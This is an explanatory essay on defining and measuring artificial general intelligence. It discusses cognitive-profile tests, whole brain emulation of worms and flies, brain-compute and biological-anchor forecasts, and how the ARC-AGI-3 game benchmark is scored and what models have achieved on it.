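Burnell and colleagues' paper profiles three imaginary systems but no real ones. Existing tests leave too many gaps to profile real systems, and many of the good tests are public.

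### Games from a Kaggle contest

To fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues launched a contest with Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. Between 17 March and 16 April 2026, entrants could submit tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries in each category and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

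In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, one of the winners in the executive functions category describes their entry, Turn Bench, a series of simple turn-based games where conditions change partway through. In one set of games, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal then changes, so a sensible player would revise their plan.

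Some models did not change course when they needed to. A version of Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this "a critical mistake", but then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. In a battle game with hidden rules, the Chinese model Qwen3-30B found the best match for its opponent on the third turn but kept testing the alternatives. It committed to a plan around turn 13, just as the rules reversed, and didn't look for a new one. The winner's five human testers found the battle games trivial.

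These failures show how a test of a single faculty can reveal more than an ordinary benchmark, which would have recorded only that the models lost. Both models could do the arithmetic, and the Claude model had even identified its mistake, but neither adjusted its behaviour when it needed to.

Turn Bench still falls far short of the kind of test that Burnell and colleagues described. Five testers are enough to show that a game is easy, but too few to show where a model falls in the distribution of human performance. The winner also concedes that rewording the instructions might change the scores, and that nobody has shown that the scores predict success in practical work.

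In November 2026, Google DeepMind turned to a different kind of unevenness with Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 simple prompts that tests whether a model answers everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). It also offered $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. A profile of average scores can hide this unreliability. A model that gets an easy question right 95% of the time has a high average, but if its errors are independent, its chance of answering correctly ten times in a row is about 60%.

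### A theory of how people differ

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people differ. Factor analysis can find an ability only if some people have more of it than others, so it reveals little about abilities that nearly everyone shares, such as knowing that a hidden object still exists. A test designer can leave those abilities out because they don't help to tell people apart, but machines may lack them. Davis found the same problem with vocational exams.

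The theory also depends on how human abilities correlate. An adult who can do calculus almost certainly remembers what happened yesterday, so a psychologist who sees a high mathematics score doesn't need to check. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for memory storage. We can therefore infer much less from a few strong results about a machine than we could about a person.

Some evidence suggests that models' abilities also tend to improve together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that AI systems' capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of computation used to train them. But that could be because developers who spend more on training improve everything at once. It doesn't show that a machine's abilities divide into the same ten groups as a person's.

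Burnell and colleagues largely accept this criticism. They expect that some human abilities will turn out not to matter for machines, and that machines will develop abilities that aren't on the list. Language models, for example, take in text directly, without seeing letters or hearing words. No person can do this, so Burnell and colleagues had to add it as an extra form of perception. They also avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term systems, because that division describes the human brain and may not apply to a machine.

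Neither framework needs the theory's account of how minds work, because both test every ability directly rather than inferring one from another. They can use the theory as a checklist, and it's a fairly good one, since psychologists have spent over a century looking for things that people can do. But the theory can't justify the weights. Memory takes up three of the ten domains in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition because of how human test scores cluster, and that clustering doesn't justify making memory 30% of a machine's score.

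### From a list to general intelligence

A system could also pass every test on a list without being able to combine the abilities tested. Suppose a developer joined ten programs, each excellent at one faculty, and sent every test question to the right program. The combination might get a perfect profile but still fail to follow a film, which requires a viewer to see, listen, remember and guess what the characters are thinking all at once. Burnell and colleagues' two composite faculties partly address this problem, and many of Hendrycks and colleagues' tasks need several abilities together, so the ten programs would probably fail some of the tests in these frameworks.

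Even a system that can combine its abilities might be less useful than its profile suggests. Decades of research link people's test scores to their success at work. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to establish such links for machines, and they recommend testing any system on the actual work it will do. Researchers could look for these links by measuring the profiles of a few dozen systems and checking how well the profiles predict performance on paid projects like those in the Remote Labor Index. If low planning scores reliably went with failure on long projects, for example, a profile could help predict which work a system would do badly.

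Until someone does this, a profile is more useful for ruling out AGI than for confirming it. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about five challenges from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which include understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. A system that fails some of them may not be an AGI, but it is unclear whether passing all five would be enough.

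## Copying the brain, and using it as a yardstick

The human brain is generally intelligent, so a faithful working copy would presumably count as an AGI without having to pass a list of tests. Some researchers hope to make such a copy. Others use the brain only as a yardstick, estimating how many calculations it performs and asking when developers will be able to afford as many. A copy has to reproduce the brain's wiring, while a machine with the brain's computing power could work in a completely different way.

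### Scan, interpret, simulate

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written after a workshop in Oxford, sets out a roadmap for building one. Technicians would first preserve a brain, cut it into slices about 50 nanometres thick and image each slice finely enough to show the thinnest nerve fibres. Software would then trace every neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses where neurons pass signals to each other, and estimate how each part behaves. Finally, a computer would run the model with a simulated body and surroundings, which would provide its sensory input and carry out its movements.

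Copying the brain is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to define or understand intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that we need only a database of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part responds to its neighbours. If rhythms in the brain turn out to bind ideas together, a correct model of the neurons will produce those rhythms whether or not anyone knows what they are for. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that researchers still need some understanding to know which details to record.

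Some criteria for deciding when a copy of the brain is good enough resemble other definitions of AGI. Sandberg and Bostrom list several criteria of success. A "functional" emulation produces brain-like activity such as sleeping and waking. A "species generic" one shows the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity, and an "individual" one also keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. Under a more demanding social criterion, the emulation could do all the tasks of some normally human job. This is close to Nilsson's employment test, and the "species generic" criterion would satisfy most people who define AGI by learning.

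An emulation also has to behave like the original for the same reasons. Sandberg and Bostrom express this with a little mathematics. Suppose the brain's state $x$ changes from one moment to the next according to a rule $f$, which also depends on the input $I$ from the senses, and the model's state $X$ changes according to a rule $F$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) \qquad\qquad X(t+1) = F(I, X(t))$$

The model is a simulation if it gives nearly the same outputs as the brain when it starts in a matching state and receives the same inputs. It is an emulation only if $F$ and $f$ are also the same rule, apart from a relabelling of the states. Since small differences can grow in a system as complicated as a brain, Sandberg and Bostrom don't expect an emulation to match the brain moment by moment. They ask only that it behave as the original might have with slightly different noise.

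*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

Researchers don't yet know how much detail $f$ has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom describe eleven levels, from large functional modules down to quantum effects inside molecules. Most participants in the Oxford workshop thought an emulation would need a level of detail between 4 and 6. Level 4 represents neurons that send brief electrical pulses, or spikes, through changing synapses. Level 5 adds the voltages and ion channels in each neuron's membrane, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals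 inside the neuron.

Whole brain emulation is feasible only if the brain's details stop mattering below some level. We can reproduce what a computer program does without modelling the currents in each transistor, but we can't ignore the small eddies in turbulent water, because they affect the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that if the brain is like turbulent water in this way, emulating it is infeasible.

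### What the worm's wiring diagram left out

Nobody has faithfully emulated the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, even though its connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, has been available for forty years. The worm is about a millimetre long, and an adult has 302 neurons by the usual count, though Zanichelli and colleagues count 300. John White and colleagues published the connectome in 1986 after some 15 years of work. It showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells.

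One reason is that a connectome shows which neurons touch, but usually not how strongly one affects another or how each responds to a signal. For that, researchers need measurements from living cells. They can film the activity of about half of the worm's neurons at once, but the detailed electrical recordings that modellers need are still scarce. Many of the worm's neurons pass on signals of varying strength instead of firing spikes, so modellers can't simply reuse the standard equations for other animals' neurons.

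The worm's neurons also send signals outside their wiring by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides, which can drift to cells that the neurons don't touch. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and measured how others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often took different paths from those the researchers had expected from the connectome. No simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides.

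White's team assembled the map from several worms, including a larva and a male, and later work found that up to 40 or 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Worms manage well with these differences, so some probably don't matter, but nobody knows which.

The OpenWorm project began building a simulated worm in 2011. Its model can crawl, but it can't yet learn or find its way towards a smell, and in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back. BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds this feedback. Its simulated worm senses a chemical, moves towards it in a realistic zigzag and senses the change. The model simulates 136 neurons in great detail, but its makers checked only five against electrical recordings. They also adjusted the synapses until the network's overall activity resembled a real worm's. This is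 a reasonable way to fill gaps, but many different settings can produce similar activity, so the match is weak evidence that the model works for the same reasons as the worm.

Other researchers have ignored the wiring. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. They would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms to reach about two minutes. Such a network could become a very good simulation, but it would not be an emulation because it doesn't copy the worm's wiring.

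### Flies, mice and neuron counts

Researchers now have complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, of much larger brains. Teams published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, in 2024 and that of a male's whole central nervous system in 2025. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the female connectome to build a model of the entire brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and help the fly start feeding.

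Predicting this much from wiring and such simple neurons is impressive, and the result suggests that the fly's connectome determines more of its behaviour than the worm's does. But feeding is a fairly direct response to a taste, and a real fly also learns, chooses mates and remembers past fights. Even genetically identical flies have individual habits, such as a preference for turning left, that last for days. An "individual" emulation would have to reproduce the habits of the fly that the researchers scanned.

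In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and fed under the control of a model like Shiu's, and presented it as an uploaded brain. The main problem with this claim is that a connectome of the brain alone leaves out the ventral nerve cord, roughly the equivalent of our spinal cord, which contains the circuits that coordinate a fly's legs. Separate software therefore had to turn the brain model's commands into steps. Viewers also can't tell from a video of a walking fly whether it shows an emulation or a good animation. A better test would be to silence the same neuron in the model and in a living fly and see whether both lost the same ability. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, and say that the field still has no standard ones.

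The largest connectome from a mouse covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The MICrONS project, which published it in 2025, found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses there. The project had also recorded many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos, and it is very rare to have both recordings and wiring from one animal. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, which is less than a millionth of the brain. People have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

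Even so, some simulations have far more neurons than anyone has mapped. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners announced a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the supercomputer Fugaku. Other teams have run networks approaching the size of a human brain. Since nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex, let alone a human one, the modellers filled in most connections using statistical rules. These simulations are useful for studying how activity spreads through a cortex and for testing computers, but they aren't copies of any animal's brain.

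The number of neurons is therefore a poor measure of how faithful a model is. A model can have as many neurons as a brain, but if it connects them at random according to average rates, it won't show which neurons actually signal to which. Zanichelli and colleagues instead rate models on ten dimensions, and no model scores well on all of them. By that standard, the 300-neuron worm is a better test of emulation than a network of billions, because researchers can at least check the result.

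Scaling up to a human brain would also be very expensive. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the roughly 100 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $10 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would take up at least 2 zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives. A scan is at least possible in principle, because a preserved brain can be imaged over as long a period as necessary. Recording the activity of every neuron in a living human brain may never be possible, so Zanichelli and colleagues want to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

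### A copy with frozen synapses

The synapses in Shiu's fly model, like those in many other brain models, never change strength. This hardly matters for simulating a fly that only has to taste sugar, but it is a serious limitation for an AGI, because brains are thought to store what they learn mainly by changing their synapses.

A perfect copy of an accountant's brain whose synapses could not change would know everything the accountant knew on the day of the scan. It could follow a conversation, since ongoing neural activity can hold a few things in mind for a short time. But if someone taught it a new tax rule in the morning, it would forget the rule by the afternoon. It would be less able to learn than Henry Molaison, who despite his amnesia could improve at tracing a star in a mirror over several days.

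Such a copy would fail any learning-based definition, as well as Sandberg and Bostrom's "species generic" criterion, which requires long-term adaptation. A language model can pick up a new game from its context even though its weights are fixed in use, but it can keep hundreds of pages there word for word. The copy, like a person, could hold only a handful of items in mind. A notebook might make up for this when learning tax rules, but it is hard to see how anyone could become a good violinist from notes.

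Under a capability-based definition, the copy might do fairly well. An employer could restart it each day with a written briefing, and it would do a day's accounts as competently as the original. It resembles the imaginary machine with every existing occupation built in, except that its skills came from a human life.

Adding plasticity, the capacity of synapses to change, is hard because a scan of a dead brain shows the synapses at only one moment, and the emulation needs the rules by which they change. Those rules have to come from experiments on living brains, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial datasets on plasticity even in young zebrafish. If someone did get the rules right, the emulation would learn new skills as efficiently as the person it was copied from. It would have a strong claim to meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI, although its makers might still not know why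 people learn so quickly.

### How many calculations a brain needs

Using the brain as a yardstick requires much less knowledge of biology than copying it. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much computing power would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. He measured it in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts.

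He gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the cost of modelling the signals between brain cells. As Carlsmith explains, the brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron probably fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. Multiplying these gives the number of times per second that a spike reaches a synapse:

$$(10^{14} \text{ to } 10^{15}) \times (0.1 \text{ to } 1) = 10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{15}$$

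A simple model uses about one operation to calculate the effect of each of these events, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Calculating when each neuron fires adds about the same amount, because there are about 10¹¹ neurons and he allows each between 100 and a million FLOP/s. He thinks learning and the brain's other forms of signalling probably fit within the same range, partly because they tend to be slower.

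The other methods provide rough checks:

- **Function.** Researchers can compare part of the brain with a program that does a similar job, then scale up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10⁹ calculations a second, which implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's output imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, but they may be doing far more arithmetic than the job requires.
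- **Energy.** Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. A brain that runs on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, this is also a ceiling on operations.
- **Communication.** AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* measures how often signals travel along connections instead of counting arithmetic. It puts the brain between about equal to the best supercomputer of the time and thirty times as powerful.

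Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He compares making this estimate to counting the bricks in a bridge, which shows how many are enough for a bridge, though a better engineer might need fewer. He is not estimating the compute needed to emulate the brain, which would mean copying it in detail.

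It is also not a definition of AGI. In 2020, Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, far more than Carlsmith's best guess, but it was not an AGI. Fugaku would count as one if Gubrud's phrase about equalling the brain "in complexity and speed" referred only to hardware.

### Turning operations into dates

Training an AGI would take much more computation than running one, so a computer may be powerful enough to run an AGI long before anyone can afford to train it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used "biological anchors", her term for brain-based estimates of the computation needed for training, to forecast when someone would be able to pay for it. Her target was "transformative AI", a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. Because this definition is based on effects, the forecast applies only roughly to the other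 kinds of AGI.

Epoch AI summarizes her six anchors. The totals assume the algorithms of 2020, and the weights reflect how plausible Cotra found each anchor.

| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Operations (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as a brain performs by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³² | 15% |
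| Genome | A brain-speed network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems in our evolutionary past | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The evolution anchor is a literal version of the idea that evolution was the brain's pretraining, and it models the average ancestor as a tiny worm.

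The lifetime anchor is the simplest to check. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ operations by age 32. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher. She thought low figures were implausible, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because, if low figures were right, the computation already used for game-playing systems would have had a good chance of producing transformative AI.

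The medium-horizon anchor carries the most weight. Its total is roughly the product of three quantities:

$$\text{training} \approx \text{operations per second of experience} \times \text{horizon} \times \text{number of examples}$$

The first quantity comes from the brain, and the number of examples comes from how much data networks of different sizes have been observed to need. The horizon is how much experience it takes to show whether a change has made the system better or worse. A network that predicts the next word gets this feedback immediately, but one learning to run a company might not get it for months. Nobody knew which horizon an AGI would need, and Cotra considered this her largest uncertainty.

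To get a date, one compares the total with what developers can afford. In 2020 the most advanced language model, GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ operations to train, so the medium-horizon anchor required 3 × 10¹¹ times as much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that constant rate,

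$$\frac{\ln(3 \times 10^{11})}{\ln 3.6} \approx 21 \text{ years}$$

which gives 2041. Cotra's full model reached later dates because it also included the larger anchors and assumed that growth would slow. Spending, for example, could never exceed 1% of the largest economy's output. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

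### Yudkowsky's objection and the forecast's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the whole approach was mistaken, because the computation needed for an AGI depends on how much its builders know about making one, and nobody knew how the two were related. A precise curve for the price of computers doesn't help if the other inputs are unknown. He pointed to Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that machines would be as capable as people by about 2010. Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹³ operations a second, several years before that date, but no such AI followed.

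Yudkowsky also thought that the amount of computation used by evolution or a brain couldn't show how much a skilled engineer would need, because evolution searched blindly and wastefully, and brains have to work with slow, noisy cells. He expected someone to find a method that needed less computation well before the 2050s. Cotra's model allowed for steadily improving algorithms, but he thought it couldn't account for a new approach that changed the problem altogether.

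Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms but defends the method as a way of setting limits. This defense is fair for the upper limit, since it would be surprising if engineers needed vastly more computation than blind evolution used to produce human intelligence. But an upper limit doesn't show how early a method needing less computation might appear, and readers naturally remembered the middle date rather than the limits.

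The early end of the forecast has also been its least accurate part. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. The retrospective draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecast with measurements from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and their efficiency roughly tripled each year instead. She had based her estimate mainly on one study of image recognition and had written that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress.

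Effective computation therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Repeating the medium-horizon calculation with the higher figure gives 11 years instead of 21, which moves the date from 2041 to 2031. When Crox corrected a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, he got 2030.

The critics' record is mixed too. Yudkowsky was apparently right that the dates were too late, but so far the reason has been faster progress with the existing approach, not the new one he expected. The blogger Nostalgebraist warned that the elaborate model depended mostly on one or two uncertain numbers, but he was thinking mainly of the falling price of hardware and mentioned algorithms only briefly. Marius Hobbhahn thought the model's forecast was too certain because it used single values for such quantities instead of ranges.

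These verdicts all compare the forecast with current expectations, because there is no agreed date for AGI's arrival. If effective computation has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, it passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ operations in about 2025. People who think AGI arrived around then could take this as support for the anchor, but those who think it is still to come would conclude that the anchor was too low.

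## What tests of unfamiliar tasks have shown

A computer can perform as many operations as a brain without learning anything, so testing whether a system can learn requires giving it unfamiliar tasks and measuring how much practice it needs. Chollet published a test of this kind alongside his formula in 2019. It is now called ARC-AGI-1, after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and the ARC Prize Foundation has since added two harder versions. The best AI systems scored under 1% on the latest, ARC-AGI-3, when it came out in March 2026, but one of them scored 100% in November.

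### Grid puzzles

Each puzzle in the first two versions gives the solver a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", that follow the same unstated rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new "before" grid. For example, the first "before" grid might contain several blue shapes and a red dot, and its "after" grid only the largest shape, now red. In the next pair, the dot is green and the largest shape turns green. If the new grid has a yellow dot, the solver should keep only the largest shape and make it yellow.

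People find such puzzles fairly easy. Two people who tried the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The average puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles often combine several rules.

For years, machines did poorly on these puzzles. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1 with a program that tried combinations of hand-written steps, and making language models larger helped little. Scores rose once systems did more computation on each puzzle during the test. In 2024, contest entrants reached 53.5% by briefly retraining a network during the test. That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On ARC-AGI-2, the best score ARC Prize listed in June 2025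 was 8.6%. By December, ARC Prize had verified 37.6% for a commercial model and 54% for a system that Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro. The highest score in ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to November 2026, is 95.8%.

Some of this progress probably came from practice, as Gemini 3's knowledge of the colour code suggested. The foundation points out that a model can invent puzzles of the same type, check its own answers and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times. A November result also casts doubt on the grid puzzles as a test of unfamiliar tasks. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

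### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win.

*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that its games test, and a public game called cd82 illustrates all of them. Exploration means pressing keys to discover that one turns a bucket and another releases paint. Modelling means working out that the bucket's direction determines where the paint lands. Goal-setting means realising that the small pattern in the corner is a target to reproduce. Planning means choosing a series of turns and pours, and changing it if the result looks wrong.

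The designers tried to make the games depend only on core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide, so they left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. A program that pressed buttons at random for a million steps was not supposed to beat any level after the first. The designers also rejected games that were too alike. If one short program could solve two games, they probably weren't different enough.

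Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. This matters because anyone can get full marks on the public games by copying a person's moves, as a program released by the foundation does. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes self-reported scores of 100% on the public games from July 2026, but these are weak evidence of how well a system learns an unfamiliar game.

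Nearly 500 members of the public tried candidate games at a centre in San Francisco (the foundation's accounts give 458 and 486). Each person had one attempt at a game, usually lasting up to 20 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

This is what the foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical person can't solve them all. The table of public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that all ten people who played one game finished it, while only two of the 14 who played another did. Altogether, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) ended with the player finishing the game, and the public games were the easier ones.

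### Scoring by moves

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, the number of moves a system needs compared with people. For one level, the score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the human baseline and $a$ is the number of actions the system took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 15, it scores (10 ÷ 15)², or about 44%. Without the square it would have scored 67%. Chollet and his colleagues wanted to penalize wasteful play heavily, so a system that takes 100 actions on the same level would get only 1%. In practice they stop a system once it has used five times the human median.

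The 1.15 limits the reward for unusually short solutions, in case a system finds an accidental shortcut. The printed formula squares this figure, which allows a level score of about 132%, but the accompanying text gives the maximum as 115%. The discrepancy matters only when the system beats the baseline, so it doesn't affect the 44% in the example.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the system completed. A system that completes only the first four levels therefore gets at most 10 ÷ 15, or 67%, however well it plays them. The final result is the average over all the games.

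Systems that perform quite differently can therefore get the same final score. A system could score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more moves than the baseline, or by matching people on some levels and failing others.

The human baseline has also changed. It was originally the second-best player on each level, but ARC Prize found that luck mattered too much, since in at least one level an early choice could rule out the shortest route. The revised paper of 20 April uses the "upper-median" player, such as the third-best out of four or five. In its September post on GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize refers simply to the median. Suppose four people finish a level in 8, 10, 14 and 20 moves, and a system takes 15:

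| Scoring | Human baseline | System's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original: second-best player | 10 | 44% |
| April paper: upper median | 14 | 87% |
| September post: ordinary median | 12 | 64% |

The two medians are the same when the number of players is odd, and "median" in September may just be shorthand. The foundation found that the April changes raised scores by about half a percentage point, much less than in this example.

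Both medians leave out people who didn't finish the level. On a hard level that most players failed, the "median human" is therefore one of the better players, and is harder to beat than a typical player.

### From 0.5% to 100%

The scores below are for private games. A harness is the software that surrounds a model and manages its memory. The September post first named the two harnesses, but the earlier scores also came from the foundation's standard setup.

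| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
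| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Not stated |

The foundation's results list gives one score per model without naming the harness. Its score for GPT-6 Astra matches the Provider Adapter score, so the other late scores may also come from similar harnesses. These scores shouldn't be compared directly with those from March to July.

The early models often noticed what a key did but failed to use what they noticed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 replays. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 saw the bucket turn and the paint pour within six steps but never connected the two. In another game, it finished the first level while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It applied the same theory to the next level, where it didn't help, and got stuck. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for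 the arcade game Breakout.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the first verified model from a leading developer to finish a whole game, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra turned its observations into usable rules, which its predecessors rarely managed. Its shorthand notes recorded where the controls were, what each one did and which moves to make next. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it used 51.7% fewer per level. Once a leading model has inferred how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected machines to still need far more moves than people even after they could finish the games.

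### What each harness lets the model remember

Astra's two scores differ because the harnesses keep different information. Under the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies, and its private reasoning is lost after each move. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record into a summary when it gets too long, a process developers call compaction.

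OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders argued there that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again at every move, because it could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could look back at no more than about 42 pictures.

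They turned on retained reasoning and compaction, two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. They estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that its official scores use one standardized approach, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair.

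Both sides had a point, and in September the foundation decided to publish both kinds of score. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal equipment, so Sol's 7.8% there should be compared with Astra's 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared it with Astra's 99.9% instead.

The adapter score measures what a model can do with the memory its developer built for it. This seems the better basis for comparison with people, because human players also remember their plans from one move to the next. A chess player who forgot her reasoning after every move and had to rely on a few notes would play much worse, but that wouldn't mean she couldn't learn chess. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. That is reasonable, because knowing what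 to write down is a useful skill, but the human testers didn't have to rely on notes.

Memory affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, even with reasoning turned off. Under the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. It did better there with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness preserves.

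Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary software that rival developers can't use, but TNW notes that it relies on documented features that any OpenAI customer can call. More importantly, neither feature contains any advice about how to play, unlike harnesses that people design for particular games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but it still scored 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% score came from the person who wrote the harness.

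### What it costs to play

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human players $115 per 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They attempted about nine games per session, so the base pay came to about $12.78 per attempt.

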